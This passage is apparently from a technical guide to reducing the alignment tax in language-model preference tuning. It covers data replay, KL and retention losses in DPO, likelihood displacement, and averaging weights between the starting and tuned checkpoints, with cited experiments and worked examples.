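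Instruction data, which pairs prompts with good responses, covers those abilities better. The best source is often the SFT data that produced $\theta_0$. If neither kind of data is available, the developer can generate text with $\theta_0$ before tuning starts.

*Jupiter-N*'s developers combined the last two options. They started from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with public post-training data. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), they replayed a subset of that data together with examples generated by the unmodified model. Generating data lets developers target particular skills, such as chat or reasoning.

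### Mixing it into training

In rejection sampling, the new data is just text to imitate, so a developer can shuffle replayed text into the same batches and use one loss for everything. DPO needs two losses, because a replayed passage has no rejected counterpart:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}.$$

When one loss averages over all the tokens in a mixed batch, the amount of replay also determines its weight. With $r$ replayed tokens for every new one, replay gets $r/(1+r)$ of the weight in the loss. If each loss has its own batch, the developer can choose the replay weight $\lambda$ and the amount of replay independently. A small replay batch with a large $\lambda$ takes little compute, but its gradient is noisy, as in PPO-ptx.

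Alternating between the two kinds of data is almost equivalent if the turns are short. A step on the new loss followed by a step on the replay loss gives

$$\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}(\theta)-\eta\,g_{\text{replay}}\big(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}(\theta)\big)\approx\theta-\eta\,(g_{\text{new}}+g_{\text{replay}}),$$

ignoring terms in $\eta^2$ and the optimizer's rescaling. The approximation fails when the turns last hundreds of steps. Replay then has to repair damage after the fact, and the result depends on which data came last. Using both kinds of data in every update is the safer default, although none of the experiments below compares it directly with alternation.

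### Pretraining text in rejection sampling

Lin and colleagues tested replay on OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data is public. They sampled text uniformly from that data and added it to 400 million tokens of alignment data, the winning responses saved from rejection sampling. They tried replay weights, meaning ratios of replayed to alignment tokens, of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Replayed text made up 20 percent of the training tokens at the lowest weight and 80 percent at the highest.

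On reading comprehension, replay gave a better trade-off between reward and capability than averaging the weights of $\theta_0$ and $\theta$. It gave a worse trade-off on common sense and translation, even though it used more data and computation.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small a part of the corpus to represent every ability. At the highest weight, it contained

$$4\times 400\text{ million}=1.6\text{ billion tokens},\qquad \frac{1.6\text{ billion}}{1.2\text{ trillion}}\approx 0.13\%$$

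of the pretraining data. The paper prints about 0.01 percent in its main text and about 0.03 percent in an appendix. The second figure is what 400 million tokens would cover, so the researchers may have left out the factor of four. The sample is tiny by any of these figures. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier work on forgetting usually involved old and new datasets of similar size, where replaying something like 10 percent of the old data was enough. Here the old dataset was 3,000 times larger than the new one.

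The percentage is only part of the explanation. A random sample of any size has roughly the same mix of topics as the corpus, so the important quantity is the amount of text it contains about a given skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to a French passage printed next to its English translation. The sample of 1.6 billion tokens would include about 16,000 such tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. At a weight of 0.25, it would include 1,000. A developer who knows which skills matter could sample more heavily from the relevant sources, but this would not help with skills that nobody thought to list.

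The results also don't rule out that pretraining text can protect translation. PPO-ptx recovered most of GPT-3's translation loss with a separate coefficient that gave the pretraining term much more weight. Lin and colleagues always changed the amount of pretraining text and its weight together, so their experiment can't show whether weighting the same text more heavily would have helped.

### Text generated by the starting checkpoint

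*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own samples can replace the missing pretraining data. All its experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In the simplest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. With ordinary training, learning each new task erased what the model had learned from the earlier ones. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each task and replayed problems generated by that copy, the model forgot nothing.

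They compared two losses on the replayed text. One is the usual next-token loss. The other is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training. If $p_0$ is the distribution of text that $\theta_0$ generates, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\big[\log p_0(z)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

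The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the second is the next-token loss on self-generated text, so the two losses have the same gradient on average. That average is zero at the start of training, because the divergence is already at its minimum, so replay has no average effect until the model's parameters change. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the whole distribution at every position, whereas the next-token loss uses only the sampled token.

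This equivalence doesn't hold for text from another source. The model's predictions don't perfectly match such text, so the next-token loss trains it toward a new distribution from the first step, while the KL loss still only penalizes changes in its predictions.

Marek and colleagues compared the KL and next-token losses by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Replay with the KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, a different open model. Replaying the OLMo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. A team that substitutes a public corpus for the model's real pretraining data should therefore use the KL loss.

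The researchers generated the text by giving the model only the marker that begins a document. The model produced text resembling pretraining data, including the opening of a clinical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. This method didn't require the model to write the user's side of a conversation, which chat models may do poorly because they are usually trained only to write responses. It also avoided the need for a handwritten list of prompts, which would cover only part of the model's knowledge.

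These results may help explain why pretraining text protected skills in the InstructGPT experiments that a KL penalty did not. Marek and colleagues applied a KL loss to broad text, which kept the coverage of pretraining text but held the model close to the reference. This preserved old skills at least as well as the next-token loss did. Broad coverage therefore seems to matter more than letting the model improve on the reference, at least in small models under supervised training.

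The KL version is easy to add to DPO, which already compares the model with a frozen reference. The training code only has to run the replayed passages through both models. To protect chat behaviour as well, the developer could add $\theta_0$'s responses to a varied set of prompts. This kind of replay also preserves the model's existing mistakes, and it can't restore anything $\theta_0$ had already lost.

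Replay also has a limit when a model has no room left for new information. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly to see whether it would then have trouble learning more. Even with replay, it could not become good at Spanish without getting worse at English, although a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Small commercial models may be closer to the heavily trained model, because developers often train them on far more data than usual to make them cheap to run. However, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model kept nearly all its scores, so the limit may not matter much for ordinary tuning.

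Replay can also shorten training. A high learning rate normally increases forgetting, but a low one needs many more steps. With replayed text in every batch, the researchers could train at a high rate and reach the same loss on the new data sooner, while avoiding most of the forgetting.

### Preference pairs as replay

A DPO user can also replay preference pairs about old skills, using the ordinary DPO loss. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) did this while teaching a model to recall facts it had absorbed from a small collection of documents. General-purpose preference pairs made up half of the training data. The model's average over six general benchmarks fell by only 0.008, less than one percentage point, during the DPO stage.

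That is a good result, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of replay. The method also reweights the pairs to cancel differences in style, which might reduce the damage even without replay. DPO often does little damage anyway. Thede and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, because comparing two responses implicitly preserves parts of the reference model's behaviour, while a demonstration specifies the new behaviour directly.

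*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting an open chat model to professional research, describes a more targeted version. Its developers built "rehearsal" pairs from mathematics, safety, instruction-following, science and multilingual data to restore abilities that earlier training had weakened. They tracked those abilities with CapTrack, using only 10 to 15 percent of each benchmark's examples so they could test many checkpoints. In their experience, applying familiar remedies consistently at every stage helped more than changing any single algorithm. Their pipeline also merges weights, so readers can't tell from the final scores how much the rehearsal pairs contributed.

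Replaying preference pairs with DPO trains the model to rank the good answer in each pair above the bad one, but the model can do that while becoming less likely to give either. Replaying text does not have this weakness.

### How DPO can make both responses less likely

Suppose a model can answer a question with No, Never or Yes, and gives them scores of 3, 2 and 1. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. In a preference pair, No is the preferred response and Never is the rejected one. For simplicity, suppose training can change only one number in the model, and each unit of change lowers the score of No by 1, lowers that of Never by 2 and raises that of Yes by 1.

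| Units of change | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Gap in log probability, No minus Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1 |
| 1 | 47% | 6% | 47% | 2 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.6% | 88% | 3 |

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference model. The loss can therefore keep falling as the gap widens, even if the preferred answer becomes unlikely and the model starts generating answers with the opposite meaning.

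Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. They show that it depends on the vectors a model uses to score tokens. If $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, the preferred token loses probability faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle w_+,w_-\rangle+\sum_{z}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle w_z,\,w_+-w_-\rangle,$$

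where the sum covers all other tokens. The first part is large when the two responses are similar, because changes that lower one tend to lower the other. The second is large when some likely alternative lies in the direction that leads from the rejected token to the preferred one, as Yes does in the example.

The researchers then produced the effect in real models, training each on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. The effect can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as the lower-case "yes".

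To train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues sampled two of the model's own responses to each prompt and labelled refusals as preferred. The model already refused most of these prompts, so both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of them. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

### Adding a retention term

The usual fix is to add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the loss. In the version used by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*,

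$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\mu\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response and $\mu$ is the weight of the term. This is the same next-token loss as in SFT. A change that lowers the probability of $y_w$ now raises the second part of the loss, even if it widens the gap.

In the example, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\mu=1$, the loss is lowest after about 0.17 units of change, when No still has a probability of 67 percent. The term nearly stops the training because the only change available soon makes the preferred response less probable. A real network has billions of weights, so training can usually widen the gap while keeping the preferred response probable.

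*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives another reading of the formula, in which minimising the combined loss is like minimising the DPO loss while keeping the average log probability of the preferred responses above some floor. The weight $\mu$ then sets the penalty for going below the floor. The developer chooses $\mu$ rather than the floor itself, so it is worth logging the probability of the preferred responses to see where it settles.

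Pang and colleagues tested the term on Llama-2-70B-chat. They sampled up to 30 solutions to each training problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained on the same pairs with and without the term. They tried weights for the term from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1. The table gives test accuracy in percent after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH (competition problems) |
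|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| That SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the retention term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat DPO by 11 points and SFT by 8. Doing SFT first and DPO afterwards didn't help, so the term has to be applied during DPO. Plain DPO made the preferred solutions less probable, especially after SFT, while DPO with the term made them more probable. SFT alone made both correct and incorrect solutions more probable.

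The explanation fits the other two benchmarks less well. On both, plain DPO left the preferred solutions about as probable as before, so there was little displacement to prevent. On MATH, SFT alone came within a point of the combination, so some of the term's benefit probably comes simply from imitating correct solutions.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the term stopped the refusal rate from falling. Removing the pairs whose two responses were too similar raised the rate further, which suggests that the term counters an effect of poorly chosen data without fixing the cause.

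It is less clear whether the term helps in ordinary preference tuning. Pang and colleagues note that their pairs came from the model itself, so both responses were fairly probable to begin with. They say they don't know whether the term is necessary for responses from other models, and they tested only tasks with a correct answer. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed standard DPO after correction for multiple testing.

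The term is easy to try. TRL, an open-source library for preference tuning, can combine the DPO and SFT losses with a weight for each, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a gentler alternative to protect correct answers that their data had marked as rejected. For such an answer $y$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big).$$

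This term is zero unless the answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The ordinary term keeps pushing the probability up even when it hasn't dropped below that level.

### What the retention term leaves unprotected

The retention term and PPO-ptx both add a next-token loss, but on different text. The retention term sees only the preferred responses to the tuning prompts. By the gradient formula used earlier, one training step changes the loss on an older skill by approximately

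$$-\eta\,\Big(\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{DPO}}\rangle+\mu\,\langle g_{\text{old}},g_w\rangle\Big),$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient of the loss on the preferred responses. The term can help if the preferred responses exercise the old skill, and it does almost nothing if they are unrelated to it. If they call for a conflicting style, the second inner product can be negative, and a larger $\mu$ then makes the damage worse.

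Yuan's experiment shows that the term guarantees little. With a weight of 0.5, it kept the preferred responses almost exactly as probable as before, while the probability of the rejected ones fell by a factor of more than a million per token. The model still lost 30 points on routing, which was unlike anything in the preference data.

A retention term also does not limit how far DPO suppresses rejected responses, which can share features with good ones. In an extreme case, Yamamoto and Kawahara's method deliberately lowered the probability of some well-formed answers, at first including the marker that ends each answer. The model learned not to stop and repeated itself endlessly until they excluded the marker from the loss.

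The term could add to the alignment tax. If another model wrote the preferred responses, the term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on off-policy data, which caused far more forgetting than on-policy training in experiments by Chen and colleagues. Sampling the responses from the current model should reduce this risk.

A developer who wants to protect both the preferred responses and unrelated skills can use all three losses:

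$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\mu\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}.$$

The developer should use different measurements to tune the two weights. If the preferred responses are losing probability, $\mu$ is too low or the pairs are too similar. If scores are falling on benchmarks outside the preference data, raising $\mu$ is unlikely to help, and the developer should increase $\lambda$ or add replay text that covers the failing skill.

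## Averaging the weights from before and after tuning

Weight averaging undoes part of the tuning after training. The developer blends the starting checkpoint with the tuned model, weight by weight, and keeps the blend with the best scores. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and capability than nearly every method they applied during training. It is less clear how much of the tuning to keep, because the setting they recommend seems to mean the opposite of what their formula implies.

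### Forming and choosing an average

The averaged model is

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share given to the tuned model. The second form shows that averaging keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of every change that tuning made. If a weight was 0.50 before tuning and 0.62 after it, then $\alpha=0.75$ gives $0.25\times0.50+0.75\times0.62=0.59$, which is three quarters of the way from the old value to the new one.

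The procedure has five steps:

1. Save $\theta_0$ and tune the model until the reward levels off, with no added protection for old skills.
2. Form averages at several values of $\alpha$.
3. Measure the reward and the capability scores of each average.
4. Discard the averages whose reward is too low and choose among the rest by capability.
5. Test the chosen model on questions that played no part in the choice.

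PPO is a partial exception to the first step because it may need a KL penalty to stay stable. Lin and colleagues found in more than 20 runs that the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward when $\beta$ was below 0.05.

The table shows what a developer might see. All of its numbers are invented.

| $\alpha$ | Reward | Translation (BLEU) | Reading comprehension (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting checkpoint) | 5.00 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
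| 0.2 | 5.72 | 29.7 | 59.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.28 | 28.7 | 58.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.68 | 27.1 | 56.4 |
| 0.8 | 6.92 | 24.9 | 53.6 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 7.00 | 22.0 | 50.0 |

If the product needs a reward of at least 6.6, the developer picks $\alpha=0.6$. That model keeps 84 percent of the gain in reward and recovers 64 percent of the loss on both benchmarks. If the product needs 6.9, the developer picks $\alpha=0.8$, which recovers only 36 percent of the loss. The last step of the procedure matters because the best of several averages may have scored highest partly by luck on the test questions.

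Averaging the weights takes no training and no GPU, and the resulting model is the same size and speed as the original. Most of the effort goes into testing. Averaging is even simpler for a model tuned with LoRA, because it only requires multiplying the LoRA update by $\alpha$.

### Why the blend still works

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. The units inside a layer can appear in any order without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained from different random starts may arrange similar units differently. Suppose one network has a unit for French followed by a unit for computer code, and another has them in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives two units that each respond to a mixture of French and code.

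The weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ don't have this problem, because tuning started from $\theta_0$ and changed each weight only a little. A given unit probably has the same role in both. Researchers call two checkpoints linearly connected when the loss stays low along the straight line between them.

A rough calculation suggests why the blend can be better than a simple compromise. Let $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ be the whole change. The loss on an old skill along the line is approximately

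$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\alpha\Delta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\langle g_{\text{old}},\Delta\rangle+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient at $\theta_0$ and $H$ describes how the gradient changes nearby. If earlier training brought the skill close to its lowest loss, the gradient is small and the last term dominates. The damage then grows with $\alpha^2$, so half of the change does only a quarter of the damage.

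If tuning continued until the reward levelled off, the reward is nearly flat around $\theta$, at the other end of the line, so a small step back lowers it very little. Giving up a share $1-\alpha$ of the change in weights loses roughly $(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain in reward, or 16 percent at $\alpha=0.6$. The invented numbers in the table follow these two rules.

Real models follow these approximations only loosely. If the gradient of the old skill is large, the damage grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and averaging recovers less. If tuning changes the weights a lot, the approximation may fail altogether, so the developer has to test different averages instead of calculating the best one.

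### Comparison with methods applied during training

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with other methods that need no pretraining data. Most of their experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning on OpenLLaMA-3B. The table lists the settings they tried.

| Method | How it limits the change | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | keeps a checkpoint from partway through the run | after 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 iterations |
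| L1 penalty | charges for the sum of the absolute changes in the weights | strength 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | charges for the straight-line distance from $\theta_0$ | strength 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | trains small added matrices | rank 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | charges for changes in the output probabilities | strength 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | keeps a share $\alpha$ of the finished change | $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 |

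They also tested a moving average of the weights, which blends checkpoints during training. When LoRA covered only the feed-forward layers, only rank 512 gave a reasonable reward (a higher rank means larger added matrices). Rank 16 was enough when LoRA also covered the attention layers.

Averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all of these methods, though the advantage is easier to trust for translation than for common sense. In the published plots, translation scores span roughly 25 BLEU points, while common-sense accuracy varies only between about 53.8 and 55.2 percent. Repeating the training could easily change differences that small.

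In PPO, averaging also beat the KL penalty. Lin and colleagues plotted that comparison only for reading comprehension, so the result may not hold for translation or common sense.

The result for early stopping is harder to explain than the others. If training moved the weights in a straight line, stopping partway would give the same models as averaging, so the difference must come from the path that training takes. The path may wind, so that an early checkpoint contains changes that later training would have reversed, whereas the average contains only a share of the net change. The experiments don't test this explanation.

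Averaging also needs only one training run to produce the whole curve, while each new penalty strength needs another run. A developer can therefore search for the best $\alpha$ much more finely than for the best penalty strength.

### The theory of diverse features

Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit of averaging to the variety of features that the two models use. A feature is anything in the input that helps with the prediction. For example, a model might recognise a dog by its shape or by the texture of its coat. If a blurred photograph hides the texture, a model that uses only texture fails, but one that uses both can still succeed. Two models that rely on different features rarely fail for the same reason, so combining them should reduce errors.

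Their mathematical version is a classifier that adds up evidence from $n$ features. Each feature fails with probability $p$, and a failed feature points to a random class. Models $a$ and $b$ each use $n$ features, of which they share $n_o$. The benefit of averaging is the mean gain in accuracy on the two models' tasks:

$$\xi=\tfrac12\big(A_a(f_{\text{avg}})-A_a(f_a)+A_b(f_{\text{avg}})-A_b(f_b)\big).$$

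Here $A_a(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on task $a$. Proposition 5.1 compares two cases. In case 1 the tasks have the same classes, and in case 2 they have no classes in common:

$$\xi^{(1)}-\xi^{(2)}=F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)-F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt n\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

$F_p$ is an increasing function that converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy. The second term on the right is the accuracy of either model alone. In the proof, averaging does not change accuracy when the tasks share no classes, so $\xi^{(2)}=0$ and the right-hand side is the whole gain for similar tasks.

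Under the formula, if each model uses $n$ features and the two share $n_o$ of them, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with $2n^2/(n+n_o)$ features. If each model uses 20 features, the average matches a single model with 40 features when they share none, about 27 when they share 10, and 20 when they share all of them.

To apply this to preference tuning, the researchers treat $\theta_0$ as a model for benchmark tasks and $\theta$ as a model for earning reward. The analogy is loose because the theory describes a one-layer classifier that picks a class, whereas OpenLLaMA-3B generates text with 26 layers. Two checkpoints from the same run also probably share most of their features. If they share 18 of 20, the formula puts the average at about 21 features, barely more than the 20 in each checkpoint. Because averaging never lowers accuracy in the formula, the theory also can't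 explain why reward falls as the developer moves back towards $\theta_0$.

The formula also seems to describe a different operation. In the paper's definitions, averaging applies both to the choice of features and to the classifier that weighs them, and the model then multiplies the two. A shared feature therefore gets four times the influence of an unshared one. The formula in the proposition gives it only twice the influence, which is what averaging the two models' outputs would do. With a factor of four, the averaged model is worth

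$$\frac{2\,(n+n_o)^2}{n+7n_o}$$

features. For $n=20$ this is still 40 with no overlap, but it falls to 20 when the models share 10 features and stays slightly below 20 until they share all of them. By this calculation, averaging two models with a large overlap gains nothing. The theory is a plausible reason for averaging to help when models have learned different things, but it is weak evidence that this is what happens in preference tuning.

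### Averaging only some of the layers

The theory led to a testable prediction that averaging should help most in the lower layers, which process the input first. These layers tend to represent basic properties such as word meanings. Both translation and helpful conversation need these properties, so the two tasks should be most similar there.

Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input block (layers 1 to 8), a middle block (9 to 17) and an output block (18 to 26). They averaged one tuned block at a time with the same block of $\theta_0$ and left the other two tuned blocks unchanged. Averaging the input block improved both reading comprehension and reward. Averaging the other blocks gave different trade-offs.

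The same pattern appeared in models tuned with DPO and PPO, and later in a 7-billion-parameter model with a different reward measure, so the observation is fairly solid, although the plots for this experiment cover only reading comprehension. The explanation that shared features cause the pattern is less certain. Tuning may instead have changed the lower layers in ways that helped neither the reward nor the benchmarks, in which case averaging would remove part of a useless change. Researchers would have to examine the features themselves to tell these explanations apart.

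Developers can use this result without knowing its cause. If averaging all the layers lowers the reward too much, they can average only the lower third and test that model too, which takes little compute.

### Fitting a ratio for each block

If layers respond differently, they may need different ratios. Lin and colleagues first checked this by hand, comparing equal ratios in all three blocks with ratios that were 0.1 lower in the output block, or in both the middle and output blocks. Some of the unequal combinations consistently beat the equal ones across the benchmarks.

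They then automated the search in a method they call heterogeneous model averaging:

1. Tune $\theta_0$ in the usual way to get $\theta$.
2. Choose an overall ratio $\alpha$ and divide the layers into $K$ blocks, normally three. Block $k$ gets its own ratio $\alpha_k$, and the ratios must average to $\alpha$.
3. Let $\theta$ answer prompts from the preference-tuning data. Take the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards and sample about 2,000 of them.
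4. Adjust the ratios by gradient descent so that the averaged model gives these answers the highest possible probability. The weights of $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ stay fixed, so training changes only three numbers.
5. Build the final model with the fitted ratios.

In symbols, if $\mathcal{D}_\theta$ is the set of saved answers, step 4 solves

$$\max_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal D_\theta|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_\theta}\log\pi_{\theta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K)}(y\mid x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac1K\sum_k\alpha_k=\alpha.$$

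The saved answers replace the reward because fitting them requires only the ordinary next-token loss. Maximising the reward directly would require another round of reinforcement learning.

The constraint on the mean protects the old skills. The model most likely to produce $\theta$'s answers is $\theta$ itself, so without the constraint the fit would probably undo the averaging. With it, the fit can only determine where to keep the changes from tuning. It will tend to keep them in the blocks that matter most to the rewarded answers and remove them elsewhere.

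Anyone who implements the method from the paper should check one formula. To enforce the constraint, the researchers write each ratio in terms of a free number $s_k$:

$$\alpha_k=\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(s_k)+\epsilon}{\sum_j\big(\sigma(s_j)+\epsilon\big)},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how unequal the ratios can become. These ratios add up to $\alpha$, so their mean is $\alpha/K$. With three blocks and $\epsilon=1$, each ratio lies between $0.2\alpha$ and $0.5\alpha$, and none can even reach the intended average. Multiplying by $K$ gives the right mean and a range of $0.6\alpha$ to $1.5\alpha$. The code then also has to keep every ratio at or below 1.

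The fitted ratios gave a better trade-off curve than plain averaging for rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Increasing the number of blocks, $K$, from 3 to 6 and 9 raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension and made the curve slightly worse, though still better than plain averaging. With more ratios to adjust, the fit can raise the reward while making everything else worse.

Fitting the ratios to a benchmark has a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues tried AdaMerging, an earlier method that uses labelled examples of a task to fit a ratio for each layer. When they used reading-comprehension examples, the resulting model did poorly on common sense. The heterogeneous method needs no benchmark data, so it suits a developer who can't list every skill worth keeping.

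### Results on Zephyr

The most detailed scores come from two public chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B tuned with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is based on Google's Gemma-7B. Lin and colleagues applied the heterogeneous method with $\alpha=0.2$. The win rate is the percentage of AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts on which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's own.

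| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the larger improvement in win rate amounts to about ten answers. Averaging probably did not noticeably reduce the quality of the chat models, but the evidence that it improved them is weaker. The table also leaves out plain averaging at the same $\alpha$, so it can't show how much the separate ratios contributed.

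The table also omits the starting checkpoints, so readers can't calculate what share of the tax the method recovered. A separate plot for Zephyr-7B-β allows a rough guess for reading comprehension. Scores in that plot range from about 38 to 42 across the plain averages from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$. If $\theta_0$ scored at the top of that range, the averaged model in the table recovered around a third of the loss.

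### What α = 0.2 means

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$ as a general setting and report that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their printed formula, the averaged model then keeps only 20 percent of the change from tuning, and it would be surprising if a model so close to $\theta_0$ lost no reward.

The published plots suggest that $\alpha$ was actually the share given to $\theta_0$. The full curve for rejection sampling covers rewards from about 5 to 7. The plot for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.6 covers rewards from 6.0 to 7.0, and the plot for base ratios between 0.2 and 0.4 covers 6.6 to 7.0. If $\alpha$ were the tuned share, the first tenth of the change would have produced about half of the total reward gain. If it is the share of $\theta_0$, these averages keep between 40 and 90 percent of the change, which fits the upper half of the curve much better.

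The Zephyr scores support the same interpretation. With $\alpha=0.2$, reading comprehension was 38.93, close to the tuned model's 37.47 and well below the top of the plot at about 42. A model made mostly of $\theta_0$ would probably have scored nearer the top.

The paper's text gives the opposite definition more than once, including in its appendix on implementation. But other formulas also contain mistakes. The block ratios add up to the wrong total, and the weight penalties have a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would reward the model for moving away from $\theta_0$. Judging by the plots, $\alpha$ is probably reversed, but only the code used for the experiments can confirm this.

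A developer should therefore read the recommendation as keeping about 80 percent of the tuned change, or $\alpha=0.8$ in the formula at the start of this section. Someone who follows the printed formula with $\alpha=0.2$ may discard most of the preference tuning. Testing several values avoids depending on either reading.

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* reports that averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward. This average was taken once, whereas the paper's main subject is merging at every training step.

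### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) ran the fullest later test in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measuring calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. They measured this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is 90 percent confident and 40 percent accurate has an error of 0.5.

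They averaged pretrained models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families with their official instruction-tuned versions. Their main method was spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Ordinary averaging produced a different curve but led to the same conclusion. The table shows two of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, where $\alpha$ is the share of the instruction-tuned model.

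| Benchmark | $\alpha$ | Accuracy: pretrained | Accuracy: tuned | Accuracy: averaged | Calibration error: tuned | Calibration error: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.9 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.7 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 0.320 | 0.065 |

On BBH, moving the weights a tenth of the way back to the pretrained model removed more than half of the calibration error. The accuracy gains are less convincing. The gain on BBH is tiny, and GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so a lead of 1.5 points over the pretrained model could be chance. Picking the best of several ratios on the same benchmark also makes such leads look larger than they are.

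Averaging gave stronger results in larger models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best averages of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models beat the instruction-tuned versions by more than 4 points and also beat the pretrained models. Scores changed smoothly with $\alpha$ in these models, and Hu and colleagues found that 0.5 worked well as a default. Scores were more erratic in smaller models, so the choice of $\alpha$ mattered more. Values above 1, which push the weights further in the direction of tuning, caused severe damage.

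These experiments support averaging as a way to recover capability, but they don't measure the alignment tax as Lin and colleagues defined it. Each average reverses part of SFT as well as part of preference tuning, because the baseline is the pretrained model. The default of 0.5 therefore doesn't carry over to an average with $\theta_0$. The researchers also didn't measure preference reward. Their nearest substitute was the instruction-following test IFEval, where scores fell as the pretrained model's share rose.

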